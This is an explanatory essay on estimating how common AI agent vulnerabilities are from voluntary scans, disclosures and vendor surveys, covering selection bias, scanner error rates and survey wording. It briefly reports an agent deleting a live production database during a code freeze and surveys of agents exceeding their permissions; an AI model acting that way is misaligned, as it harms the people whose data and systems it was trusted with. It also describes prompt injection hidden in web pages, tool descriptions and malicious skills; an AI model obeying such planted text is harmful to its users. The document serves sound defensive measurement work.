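# Estimating How Common AI Agent Vulnerabilities Are from Voluntary Reports

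## What is being counted, and who reports it?

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, browsing the web, editing files or sending messages. Agents have the security weaknesses of other software and some of their own, such as a tendency to follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Much of the evidence on how common these weaknesses are comes from volunteers. Some users scan their own machines and share the results, researchers publish flaws they find, and a few victims file incident reports. Most users report nothing. The reported cases are not a random sample of all agents, because there is no list of all agents to sample from. Epidemiologists face a similar problem when only some doctors report a disease.

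A developer uses a coding agent with four skills, which are packages of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a task. The developer installed them from a registry, a public catalogue of such packages. The agent also connects to two MCP servers, programs that offer it tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. The developer runs a scanner, software that checks the agent's set-up for possible weaknesses, and it flags three. One skill contains a password in plain text, another tells the agent to read public web pages, and a tool description on one of the MCP servers includes a sentence that looks like a hidden order to the agent. The developer can delete all three components and tell no one, post a warning, or write to the registry. Depending on that choice, the scan adds three cases, one case or no cases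 to someone's statistics.

### Findings, vulnerabilities, exploitable failures, incidents

A finding is one flag from a scanner, whether or not it is correct. A vulnerability is a real weakness. An exploitable failure is a weakness that an attacker could use to cause harm in the set-up where it occurs. An incident is an event in which harm or a near miss occurred, or allegedly occurred.

The developer's findings could fall anywhere along this line. The odd sentence in the tool description may be a clumsy usage note rather than a vulnerability. The skill that reads web pages is a real weakness, because a stranger can plant text on a page. Whether anyone can exploit it depends on what else the agent can do. An attacker has reason to target an agent with access to credentials and a command line, but not one isolated on an empty test machine.

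Published reports can easily mix these categories. ToxicSkills, a study by the security company Snyk (2026), scanned 3,984 skills from two registries, ClawHub and skills.sh. According to its headline, 36% of skills contained prompt injection (hidden instructions to the agent), and there were 1,467 malicious payloads. In the body of the study, 1,467 is the number of skills with at least one finding of any severity, which is 36.82% of the total. The prompt-injection detector flagged 2.6% of skills on ClawHub, and human reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads, about one nineteenth of the number in the headline. Snyk also published the scanner's output for one malicious skill, which contains six findings. One is a "secret", the password to an archive, which the skill's author had written into the public installation instructions. Nobody could gain by stealing that password, and the danger was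 in the archive.

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* studied about 19,000 public code repositories for MCP servers. An AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities on its first run. The company estimated that 600 to 1,650 of the repositories (3.1% to 8.6%) were exploitable.

Incidents do not always correspond to findings either. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident involving the software company Replit, in which a coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze. The agent had access to the database, and empty inputs had misled it. No attacker was involved, and a scan of the agent's tool descriptions would probably have found nothing.

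Weaknesses and incidents also need different measures. Prevalence is the share of a stated population that has a weakness at a stated time. Incidence is the number of new events per unit of exposure, such as incidents per thousand agent runs. Prevalence depends on the date. For example, of the 76 malicious payloads that Snyk confirmed, 8 were still on ClawHub when the study came out. If conditions are steady and the weakness is uncommon, prevalence is roughly the rate of new cases multiplied by how long they last. If two in every hundred set-ups become weak each month and each stays weak for three months, prevalence is about 6%. But conditions have not been steady, as Snyk found that daily submissions of skills rose from under 50 to over 500 within a few weeks in early 2026.

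### Per skill, per installation, per user, per run

Even if every weakness were known, how common they are would depend on the unit counted: skills, installations, users or runs. Suppose a registry lists 100 skills. Five hundred users have made 2,000 installations from it, and their agents complete 50,000 runs in one month. The table compares a case where 13 obscure skills are flawed with one where the only flawed skill is among the most popular.

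| Unit | Total | 13 obscure skills flawed | 1 popular skill flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills listed | 100 | 13 (13%) | 1 (1%) |
| Installations | 2,000 | 40 (2%) | 300 (15%) |
| Users with a flawed skill | 500 | 30 (6%) | 300 (60%) |
| Runs that load a flawed skill | 50,000 | 100 (0.2%) | 20,000 (40%) |

All the percentages are correct, but the first situation looks worse to someone auditing the registry, while the second is far worse for its users. The share of users exceeds the share of installations in both columns because each user has several skills and is counted if any one of them is bad. Even the last row measures exposure rather than harm. If one of the 50,000 runs ended in data theft, the incident rate would be 0.02 per thousand runs.

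The ToxicSkills study counts listings but draws a conclusion about installs. Snyk found at least one critical flaw in 534 of the 3,984 skills, or 13.4%, and told readers that a skill they had installed in the past month had a 13% chance of a critical flaw. That follows only if people install skills evenly across the registry, and the top 100 skills on skills.sh had no findings in the three categories that Snyk rates critical. (Snyk had tuned its detectors to avoid false alarms on popular skills, which may partly explain the zero.) Counting by listing also gives more weight to whoever uploads most. Snyk counted a malicious skill again each time it reappeared under a new name or author, and it traced more than 40 skills to one account. If all of those were in the scan, that account contributed about 1% of all listings.

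The population can change along with the unit. Snyk's product page *Evo Agent Scan* presents the same 13.4% as a share of "all agent skills", which would include private skills and those in every other registry. The denominator, the number of systems the counted cases came from, was 3,984 public listings. The target population, all the systems the page makes its claim about, is much larger, and nobody has counted it.

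### The voluntary channels

Reports reach the public by several routes, and what matters about each is who decides, and at what moment.

Under an opt-in arrangement, no data leave the machine until the user acts. For example, Snyk's command-line tests of infrastructure code run locally and send results to the company's platform when the user adds a "report" option. Under an opt-out arrangement, data are sent unless the user objects. Aqua Security collects usage data from its scanner Trivy unless the user sets a flag to disable this, and SonarSource's *Telemetry and privacy* describes the same default for a command-line code checker. Opt-out usually includes more people, because most never change the setting. But Aqua Security does not collect scan results, and SonarSource collects which commands people ran and whether they succeeded. These data could help supply the denominator of a vulnerability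 rate, but they contain no cases to count in the numerator.

A public disclosure is a researcher's or user's account of a particular flaw. It can prove that a kind of failure exists, but it doesn't list the systems where the author looked and found nothing. Bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws, have a similar gap. The company normally pays for only the first valid report of a flaw, so participants have little reason to submit tests that found nothing or flaws that someone else has already reported.

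Surveys of firms have a denominator, the firms that answered, but they collect beliefs. In Snyk's *The End of Human Speed Security*, 73% of the security leaders surveyed fear that agents will leak data. This figure does not measure how many leaks occur. Incident submissions to public databases instead start with harm that someone has noticed and thought worth writing up.

### Snyk Agent Scan

Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025), for example, announced a free scanner that found the MCP servers on a user's machine, connected to them and checked their tool descriptions for hidden instructions. Part of the check ran on Invariant Labs' computers, so the scanner sent tool names and descriptions there, and the company collected them for security research. The company told users who did not want to share their descriptions not to use the scanner. Snyk later acquired Invariant Labs, and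 MCP-Scan became Snyk Agent Scan.

The current tool looks for agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, and inspects their MCP servers and skills. According to the documentation as of 30 May 2026, users need a Snyk account and an access token. Snyk receives skills, the names of agent applications, and tool names and descriptions, but does not store or log the contents and results of tool calls. Scanning a local MCP server runs the command in its configuration, so the tool first shows the user the command and asks for consent. It does not ask for similar consent to send data to Snyk, which users accept by using the tool.

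The terms used to include a limited opt-out, which never covered the component data. In the documentation for version 0.5.0, Snyk said that it assigned each user's scans a "unique, persistent, and anonymous ID" for analysis, and that an opt-out flag would stop the tool from sending it. The copy in Ecosyste.ms' *snyk/agent-scan*, an index entry from 7 April 2026, has the same passage. By 30 May, the documentation no longer mentioned the ID or the flag. It does not make clear whether Snyk stopped linking repeated scans or now links them some other way, such as through the account. This matters for estimation because, without some such link, one user who scans daily looks like thirty users in a month.

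So if the scanner in the opening example had been Agent Scan, the developer would have shared the relevant data before seeing any finding. The decision that matters is whether to run the tool. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised teams to think carefully before adopting it, partly because scans send component data to Snyk and partly because teams need to check the false alarm rate themselves. Organisations that take such advice seriously may be missing from Snyk's data, and they are unlikely to be typical. Some selection also happens during a scan. Snyk advises users to decline any server with an unfamiliar or suspicious command, and the tool does not start servers they decline. Careful users may therefore exclude the servers most likely to be malicious.

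Snyk publishes aggregate results. Its *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server. Of those developers, 1 in 7 had at least one finding and 1 in 12 had a high or critical one. If developers without MCP servers had none of these findings, the shares among all developers would be about 1 in 14 and 1 in 24. The company's press release puts the sample at nearly 9,700 environments. The figures on skills come from a separate group of corporate design partners (Snyk, 2026), so the skills and MCP percentages have different denominators. The landing page for the full report, Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026), describes the developers as "surveyed" in one place and "scanned" in another. "Scanned" is more accurate because the data are telemetry.

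Snyk did not explain how the environments came into the sample when it announced these figures. They could belong to individuals who ran the free tool, to employees of customers, or to both, and the difference is large. According to Snyk's *Activation and deployment*, an employer can install the corporate product on every machine through its device-management system, and each machine then sends data to the company's account. In that case, employers rather than developers choose whether to take part. Snyk was more explicit about its sample in another 2026 report, *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface*. The title refers to enterprises in general, but the methodology note limits the data to organisations that use Snyk and successfully completed a certain scan.

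### From the population to the published count

A weakness is included in a published count only after several steps, each with its own probability: a system must exist, someone must scan it, the scanner must flag it, someone must share the result, and someone must record it.

Cases drop out at every step. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security*, the documentation for its corporate product, illustrates these losses. The product cannot yet locate any components of the agent OpenCode, so weaknesses in them go unscanned. It checks local MCP servers against a catalogue and marks any server not listed there as "Discovery only", with no risk assessment. Among the components it does assess, only those scoring 600 or more out of 1,000 raise an issue by default.

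For a single kind of weakness, the expected count is

*C* = *N* × *r* × [ *p* × *a*₁ × *Se* × *b*₁ + (1 − *p*) × *a*₀ × (1 − *Sp*) × *b*₀ ]

Here *N* is the number of systems and *p* the prevalence. The chance that someone scans a system is *a*, the chance that someone shares a flagged result is *b*, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mark systems with and without the weakness. *Se* is sensitivity, the share of truly vulnerable systems that the scanner flags. *Sp* is specificity, the share of systems without the weakness that it leaves unflagged. The chance that a shared result gets into the record is *r*. The first product in the brackets gives the true cases and the second the false alarms. That makes one equation with nine unknowns, and very different worlds satisfy it:

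| Step | Rare weakness, good reporting | Common weakness, poor reporting | No weakness, false alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that exist | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Systems with the weakness | 2,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Someone scans | 400 of these (20%) | 1,000 of these (5%) | 10,000 of all systems (10%) |
| Scanner flags | 300 (75%) | 600 (60%) | 300 (3%), all wrongly |
| Someone shares | 150 (50%) | 150 (25%) | 150 (50%) |
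| Someone records | 120 (80%) | 120 (80%) | 120 (80%) |

The first two columns leave out false alarms to keep the arithmetic short. A reader who sees only the 120 cannot tell whether 2%, 20% or none of the systems are vulnerable.

Trends in the count can also mislead. Version 0.5.0 of Agent Scan inspected skills only if the user asked for it, but by 30 May 2026 Snyk had made skill inspection the default. Findings about skills would rise after such a change even if the skills themselves had not got worse.

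A vendor knows how many machines it scanned, so it can calculate a proportion, which a reader with only a count cannot do. Snyk's 1 in 7 is such a proportion, and it does not depend on *N* or *r*. It is the share of scanned developers with MCP servers whose set-ups the scanner flagged. Estimating the share of all developers with MCP servers who have an exploitable failure would also require knowing how often the flags are right, how often the scanner misses a real weakness, and whether developers who get scanned are more or less vulnerable than those who do not.

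## How far can a large voluntary sample mislead?

Suppose scanners never make mistakes. A company could still collect thousands of correct results and get the prevalence badly wrong, because people who run a scan and share the result may differ from people who do neither. The sharing rate is the probability that someone scans a given system and shares the result. The size of the error depends on this rate and on how much it differs between vulnerable systems and the rest.

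### The selection ratio

Let *p* be the true prevalence, *s*₁ the sharing rate of vulnerable systems and *s*₀ the sharing rate of all others. Out of *N* systems, the sample receives about *N* × *p* × *s*₁ vulnerable ones and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *s*₀ others. Dividing the vulnerable count by the other count gives the odds of vulnerability in the sample:

observed odds = [ *p* / (1 − *p*) ] × [ *s*₁ / *s*₀ ]

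Here *p*/(1 − *p*) is the true odds and *s*₁/*s*₀ is the selection ratio. *N* cancels out, so population size makes no difference, and neither does the general level of sharing.

In a hypothetical population of 1,000 agents, 100 are vulnerable. If users of vulnerable agents share at a rate of 2% and everyone else at 6%, the sample contains 2 vulnerable agents and 54 others, so the prevalence appears to be 3.6%. If the rates are swapped, the sample contains 6 vulnerable agents and 18 others, and the prevalence appears to be 25%. The true prevalence is 10% in both cases, and the error can't be detected from either sample alone.

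The formula can also be used to estimate the true share from the share in the sample. In Snyk's data, 1 in 7 developers with MCP servers were vulnerable. If vulnerable developers were three times as likely as others to end up in the data, the true share would be 1 in 19, or about 5%. If they were a third as likely, it would be 1 in 3.

### Why more volunteers do not help

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng described the same error in a way that brings out the role of sample size. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that for any sample

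sample share − true share = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

where *f* is the fraction of the population that shares and *σ* is the standard deviation of what is being measured, which for a yes-or-no property is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The remaining term, *ρ*, is the correlation between sharing and being vulnerable, taken across the whole population, including everyone who stayed silent.

To derive the formula, let *R* be 1 if a system's result is in the sample and 0 if not, and let *Y* be 1 if the system is vulnerable and 0 if not. The share of vulnerable systems in the sample is the average of *R* × *Y* divided by the average of *R*. Subtracting the average of *Y* leaves the covariance of *R* and *Y* divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the square root in the formula. The identity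 is exact for any sample, random or not, in which the recorded values are correct.

Suppose that one million agents are deployed, the true prevalence is 10%, and 20,000 users share results with a correlation of 0.02. Then *f* is 0.02, √((1 − *f*)/*f*) is 7 and *σ* is 0.3, so the error is 0.02 × 7 × 0.3 = 0.042. The prevalence in the sample is therefore 14.2% instead of 10%. A simple random sample of about 51 agents would typically be off by the same amount. Meng's formula for this effective sample size is approximately *f*/(1 − *f*) divided by *ρ*².

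In this example, a correlation of only 0.02 means that 2.8% of vulnerable users share, compared with 1.9% of others, a selection ratio of about 1.5. Meng warns against judging these correlations by eye, because their possible range is narrow when few people share. Even if no vulnerable user shared anything, so the sample showed a prevalence of zero, the correlation would be only −0.048.

The table shows what happens if more people volunteer from the same million agents while the selection ratio stays at about 1.5.

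| Shared results | Sample shows, on average | Usual 95% interval | Random sample with the same typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.2% | 9.4% to 19.0% | 38 |
| 2,000 | 14.2% | 12.7% to 15.7% | 49 |
| 20,000 | 14.2% | 13.7% to 14.7% | 51 |
| 200,000 | 14.2% | 14.0% to 14.4% | 51 |

The usual confidence interval accounts for random sampling error, which shrinks as results accumulate, but not for the bias, which stays at 4.2 points. The interval from 200 results is wide enough to include the true rate of 10%, but the interval from 20,000 is far too narrow to include it. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

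Sample size helps when the sample approaches a full census, because (1 − *f*)/*f* then goes to zero. According to the blog post *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a 99% sample would have almost no error even if the sampling were somewhat biased. Large samples that fall well short of a census can still mislead. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.05, data on half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would give an estimate no more accurate than one from 400 random observations.

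Calculating *ρ* requires a true figure from outside the sample, because everyone in the sample has shared. Meng used the result of the 2016 US presidential election to check a large academic survey of voters, and found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would estimate his support about as accurately as answers from 400 randomly chosen voters. If half of the population supported Trump, a correlation of that size would mean that his supporters were only about 10% less likely than others to be in the data.

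The problem persisted in the survey's 2024 round, which *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examined state by state. The estimate of Trump's vote share was within the usual margin of error in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but missed by more than ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

### Three surveys of vaccination

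In 2021, researchers could check large voluntary samples against the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's (CDC) official count of COVID-19 vaccinations. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys that estimated how many American adults had received a first dose.

| | Delphi-Facebook | Census Household Pulse | Axios-Ipsos |
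|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 250,000 a week | 75,000 a wave | 1,000 a wave |
| People invited | Active Facebook users | Households with a known phone number or email address, about 81% of the Census Bureau's list | Members of a panel recruited by post, with tablets and internet access for those who had none |
| Weighted by education and race | No | Yes | Yes |
| Error in mid-May 2021 | 17 points | 14 points | 4.2 points |

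The smallest survey did best, with a 95% interval that contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Household Pulse interval almost always missed it. The Delphi-Facebook intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the CDC figure. In April 2021, that survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

Better-educated people were more likely both to answer and to be vaccinated, which explains part of the error. Adults with no education beyond high school were 39% of the population but 21% of the Delphi-Facebook sample, even after weighting. In the Household Pulse data, 39% of that group had been vaccinated, against 67% of people with postgraduate degrees. But the Household Pulse adjusted for education and race and was still 14 points off, so something else must have contributed. Bradley and colleagues suggest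 political partisanship and rural residence as possible causes, since neither of the large surveys adjusted for them.

The researchers also reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, the variables they could reproduce from Delphi-Facebook's method. The reweighted estimate was 2 points too high, while Delphi-Facebook's was 11 points too high at the time. Most of the small survey's advantage therefore came from how Ipsos had recruited people rather than from later adjustments. Small surveys can also be inaccurate, though, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys they checked missed the CDC figure too.

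The two large surveys also got the trend wrong, as their error grew from a few points in January to 14 and 17 points in May. This could happen even if people's willingness to respond never changed. If vaccinated people were always 2.2 times as likely to answer as others, a true rate of 5% would appear as 10%, and a true rate of 60% as 77%. Similarly, if a weakness were spreading among agents and affected users were more likely to share their scans, voluntary scans would overstate its spread.

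*Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to Bradley and colleagues, argues that the correlation *ρ* is a poor guide to whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends, partly because it can rise when nothing about the sampling has changed. The paper also points out that the framework does not account for errors other than sampling bias. Bradley and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation combines all errors, including those from question wording, into one number. Anyone using the data is therefore off by the full 17 points, though self-selection may be responsible for only part of that error.

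The pattern also appears in India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compared two surveys of vaccination there with official records. Both surveys overestimated vaccination, and the one with a median of 25,000 responses was less accurate than the one with 2,700.

### Who scans, and who shares?

For agents, there is no official count to check against, and the evidence on people's motives is indirect. One can reasonably argue that the selection ratio is above or below 1.

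**Careful users scan more.** If people who take precautions also run scanners, vulnerable systems are under-represented and the ratio is below 1. The vaccine surveys fit this pattern because vaccinated people were more likely to answer. Firms also cannot scan agents they do not know about. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 47% of surveyed organisations lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports on another survey, in which 82% of organisations had discovered agents they had not known about within the past year and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. Forgotten agents that still hold credentials are probably worse protected than average, and they are the least likely to be scanned.

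People may run a scanner because something has just gone wrong, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, which would push the ratio above 1. The Cloud Security Alliance says that incidents are leading firms to prioritise risk management and monitoring. This is weak evidence because its announcement does not compare firms that had incidents with firms that did not.

**Firms withhold bad results.** A firm that finds a vulnerability in its own system has to consider how customers, lawyers and attackers would respond if it published. Its reasons for silence seem much stronger than those of a voter who would rather not discuss politics, and a 10% difference in response rates among voters was enough to make a huge sample misleading. If vulnerable firms were half as likely to publish as others, a true prevalence of 10% would appear as 5.3% in the published results.

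How much this matters depends on the reporting channel. Users of Snyk Agent Scan cannot hold back a bad result, because the tool sends the data before they see the outcome, but someone writing a forum post has already seen the result and can choose not to share it.

**Whether a clean result is published depends on who ran the scan.** People have little reason to post about a scan that found nothing. If nobody shares clean results, *s*₀ is zero and every system in the sample is vulnerable, whatever the true prevalence. Bug bounties and public disclosures come close to this extreme. A company selling a skill or an MCP server has the opposite incentive, to publish a clean scan and withhold a bad one. Prevalence estimates for the same software could therefore differ greatly between forum posts and product pages.

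These motives act at different steps, and their effects multiply. Suppose vulnerable users are half as likely as other users to scan, but three times as likely to post the result if they do. The selection ratio is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and a true 10% appears as 14%. If a forum then persuades everyone to post clean results as readily as bad ones, the ratio drops to 0.5 and the reported share falls to 5%. Readers might mistake that drop for a large improvement in security, even though the agents haven't changed.

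### Surveys of firms

A surveyor decides whom to ask, which seems to avoid some of this, but people still decide whether to answer and have to interpret the question. In six surveys published in 2026, the share of firms that had trouble with agents ranged from 47% to 98%.

Companies that sell related products paid for or supported all six studies. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, announced one result in February, and DIGIT's *Half of firms report AI agent security incidents* (2026) covered its next one in November. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, did the survey in Mascellino's article for the security vendor Cequence. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, did the survey on unknown agents for Token Security. Its *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes another survey, done for Zenity.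 The data-security company Rubrik supported the study by Economist Enterprise (2026).

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported, over the past year where stated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, February | 750 | "Experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident (past year) | 88% |
| Gravitee, November | 900 | Experienced a security or privacy incident (past year) | 52% |
| EMA for Cequence | 202 | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
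| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 | A security incident involving an agent (past year) | 47% |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 | An agent-related incident (past year) | 65% |
| Economist Enterprise with Rubrik | Over 800 | A disruptive agent-related incident | 98% |

Gravitee's figure fell from 88% to 52% in under a year, but the earlier figure, from February, includes suspected incidents. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) quotes the question, which asked respondents in December 2025 whether their organisation had "experienced or suspected" an incident. In DIGIT's account of the later survey, firms "had experienced" one. DIGIT also reports several trends since April 2026, including a rise from 7% to 16% in the share of organisations with more than 150 agents, but it gives no trend for incidents. That rise would make a sharp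 fall in incidents somewhat surprising.

If the true share was 52% all along and the question had not changed, firms with incidents would have had to be almost seven times as likely as others to answer the earlier survey. That is possible but seems unlikely, so the wording probably explains much of the gap. Wording cannot explain every difference between surveys, though. According to Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*, 49.8% of respondents to an October survey by Salt Security "report or suspect" unauthorised operations by agents. That is 38 points below Gravitee's 88%, although both questions count suspicions.

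Gravitee's figure conflicts similarly with one from the business-software company ServiceNow. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*, reported ServiceNow's 88% less than three weeks before Gravitee's figure of 52% for the UK and the US together. If a third of Gravitee's respondents were British, as in its earlier survey, about 34% of the American firms must have had an incident for both figures to be right. A gap that large between two similar economies is hard to believe.

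According to the news site TechInformed, EMA's 65% combines the 29% of respondents who reported a measurable impact on the organisation with the 36% who reported a near miss that someone caught in time. As in the Replit case, such events need not involve an attacker. The survey sampled only organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. For harmful events in such organisations, the 29% is more relevant than the 65%.

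The Token Security survey must have defined an incident differently from EMA's survey. The Cloud Security Alliance says no respondent reported an incident without material business impact, whereas more than half of the firms with out-of-scope actions in EMA's survey had only near misses. The 78% in DigiCert's *AI Trust Pulse* is the share of respondents who experienced AI-related incidents or identified AI-related vulnerabilities, so a firm that found and fixed a flaw counts the same as one that lost data.

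Even within one survey, the choice of question can nearly double the result. In the Zenity survey, 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, but only 8% said that agents never do. Zenity's chief executive presented the 8% as meaning that violations are routine for "9 in 10 organizations". The difference between 53% and 9 in 10 may consist largely of respondents who were unsure whether violations had happened, which is different from saying that they happen routinely.

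The two Cloud Security Alliance surveys come closest to a fair comparison, because the same organisation questioned IT and security professionals online a few months apart. Their results still differ by 18 points (47% against 65%). Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points between random samples of this size. For selection alone to explain the gap, the selection ratio would have to be about twice as high in one survey as in the other. But each sponsor helped to write its questionnaire, so differences in the questions may explain the gap instead.

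Separating these explanations would require knowing how many people the surveyors invited and who declined. The announcements by Gravitee and the Cloud Security Alliance give no response rates. Gravitee's February survey did target a defined group. According to the news site IT Brief UK, the polling company Opinion Matters questioned 500 people in the US and 250 in the UK, all in senior technology roles at organisations with more than 250 employees. Some questionnaires have no such limits. *AI Agent Security & Identity*, for instance, is an open web form, and people interested in agent security are the most likely to fill it in.

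Gravitee extrapolated from its respondents to all large firms. According to CSO Online, the company multiplied the average of 36.9 agents per responding business by government estimates of 85,250 businesses with at least 250 employees, which gives about 3.1 million agents. The calculation assumes that firms that did not answer have as many agents, on average, as those that did. If non-respondents had half as many, the total would be little more than half as large, because the 750 respondents are under 1% of those businesses.

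The share of firms that have an incident is also much higher than the share of agents that have one. Suppose every firm had 37 agents, each with the same independent chance of an incident in a year. If that chance were just under 6%, 88% of firms would have at least one incident, and if it were 2%, 52% would. Real incidents cluster in badly run firms, so these numbers are only illustrative.

Respondents also can't report incidents they didn't detect. In the Zenity survey, 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, while 44% had low or no confidence. Some of the firms that reported no incident must have had one without noticing. The surveys may therefore overstate the problem by counting suspicions and near misses, and understate it by missing undetected incidents, and a larger sample would not reduce either error.

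## How much of the figure comes from the scanner?

The calculations about sharing assumed that every scan result was correct. Real scanners flag harmless skills and miss harmful ones, so even a scan of every agent would give the wrong prevalence. Researchers can measure a scanner's error rates by running it on items they already know to be harmful or harmless. If the same rates hold in the population of interest, they can use simple algebra to correct the prevalence estimate.

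### The Rogan-Gladen correction

*Se* again stands for sensitivity (the share of vulnerable items flagged) and *Sp* for specificity (the share of clean items left unflagged), so 1 − *Sp* is the false-positive rate. If *p* is the true prevalence and *q* is the share of all items that the scanner flags, then

*q* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

The first product is the correct flags and the second is the false alarms. Multiplying out gives *q* = *p* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), and solving for *p* gives

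*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. For example, if a scanner with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 12.5% of agents, the true prevalence is (0.125 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 10%.

The corrected figure can depend heavily on a few test results used to estimate specificity. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 225 pregnant participants in an East African study who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's sensitivity (94.1%) and specificity (96.9%), as estimated in an outside study, lowers the figure to 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none of them had, the corrected figure would be 5.7%, and if two had, it would be −1%.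 The standard error of the 2.4% estimate is 3.7 percentage points, more than the estimate itself, and about four fifths of the variance comes from those 32 people.

Edwards and colleagues explain that a negative prevalence estimate means the assumed error rates could not have produced the observed share of flags at any prevalence. For a scanner that does better than chance, the flagged share has to lie between the false-positive rate (if nothing is vulnerable) and the sensitivity (if everything is). If those two rates are equal, the denominator of the estimate is zero and the flags can't be used to estimate prevalence.

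### Why false alarms dominate when a weakness is rare

When a weakness is rare, almost everything the scanner examines is clean, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. The share of flags that are correct is called the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives it as sensitivity (*Se*) times true prevalence (*p*), divided by the share of all items flagged (*q*).

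*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best overall, skill-vetter running on the model Qwen3.6, caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the benign ones. The table applies those rates to different true prevalences.

| True prevalence | Share flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
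|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.6% | 79% |
| 5% | 10.6% | 44% |
| 1% | 7.2% | 13% |
| 0.16% | 6.4% | 2% |
| 0% | 6.3% | 0% |

The 0.16% row is realistic, since Yang and colleagues cite a study that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At that prevalence, the share of skills flagged by one of the best available scanners would be forty times the share that are malicious. The flagged share also barely changes between the last three rows, so a reader could hardly use it to tell a registry with 1% malicious skills from one with none.

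Real scans look similar. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports scan results for 67,453 ClawHub skills as of 31 May 2026. VirusTotal, a service that combines about seventy antivirus engines, flagged 5,225 of them. The registry's final review judged only 150 of those, or 3%, to be malicious. That review was also automated, so the 3% is only a rough guide.

Many false alarms come from behavior that a skill needs in order to work. Yang and colleagues traced the findings behind wrongly blocked skills and found that 36% concerned access to credentials or local files. One skill that makes phone calls for its user was blocked because it sent its API key to the service that had issued the key. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for researchers, reports the same pattern in its own scan. Eleven of its 163 skills had a critical finding, and eight of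 those eleven name a credential in their header, which the maintainers list as a systematic cause of false positives. The maintainers warn that their scan counts are "not a vulnerability census".

*SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skills and flagged 1.75%. The highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools, such as skills for penetration testing. *SkillsMetric* still calls 1.75% a lower bound on the prevalence of risky content, because the scan did not cover scripts that come with the skills. The figure is a lower bound only if "risky" includes legitimate tools whose behavior looks dangerous. The true share of malicious skills could be above or below 1.75%.

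### What happened when researchers read the surrounding code

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, collected 238,180 different skills from three marketplaces and GitHub. As of March 2026, the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory.

Much of the gap between the two marketplaces seems to come from their scanners. Those figures make ClawHub look twice as dangerous as skills.sh, but the ratio was smaller when Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same tools on both. Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner flagged 16.7% of skills on ClawHub and 14.0% on skills.sh, and an analysis by the language model GPT-5.3 flagged 38.8% and 27.3%. The scanners also rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Of the 27,111 skills.sh skills that five scanners all examined, at least one scanner flagged 8,402, and all five flagged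 only 33.

False alarms accumulate when results are grouped. At least one scanner flagged 19.3% of the skills on skills.sh, but 45.9% of repositories contained a flagged skill, because a repository with many skills has many chances of a false alarm. Similarly, if a scanner wrongly flags 3% of clean components and a developer has five of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 1 in 7. Snyk reported a finding for the same share of developers with MCP servers. The inputs here are hypothetical and the match is a coincidence, but a scanner that is right about 97% of clean components could produce Snyk's figure even if no developer had a real weakness.

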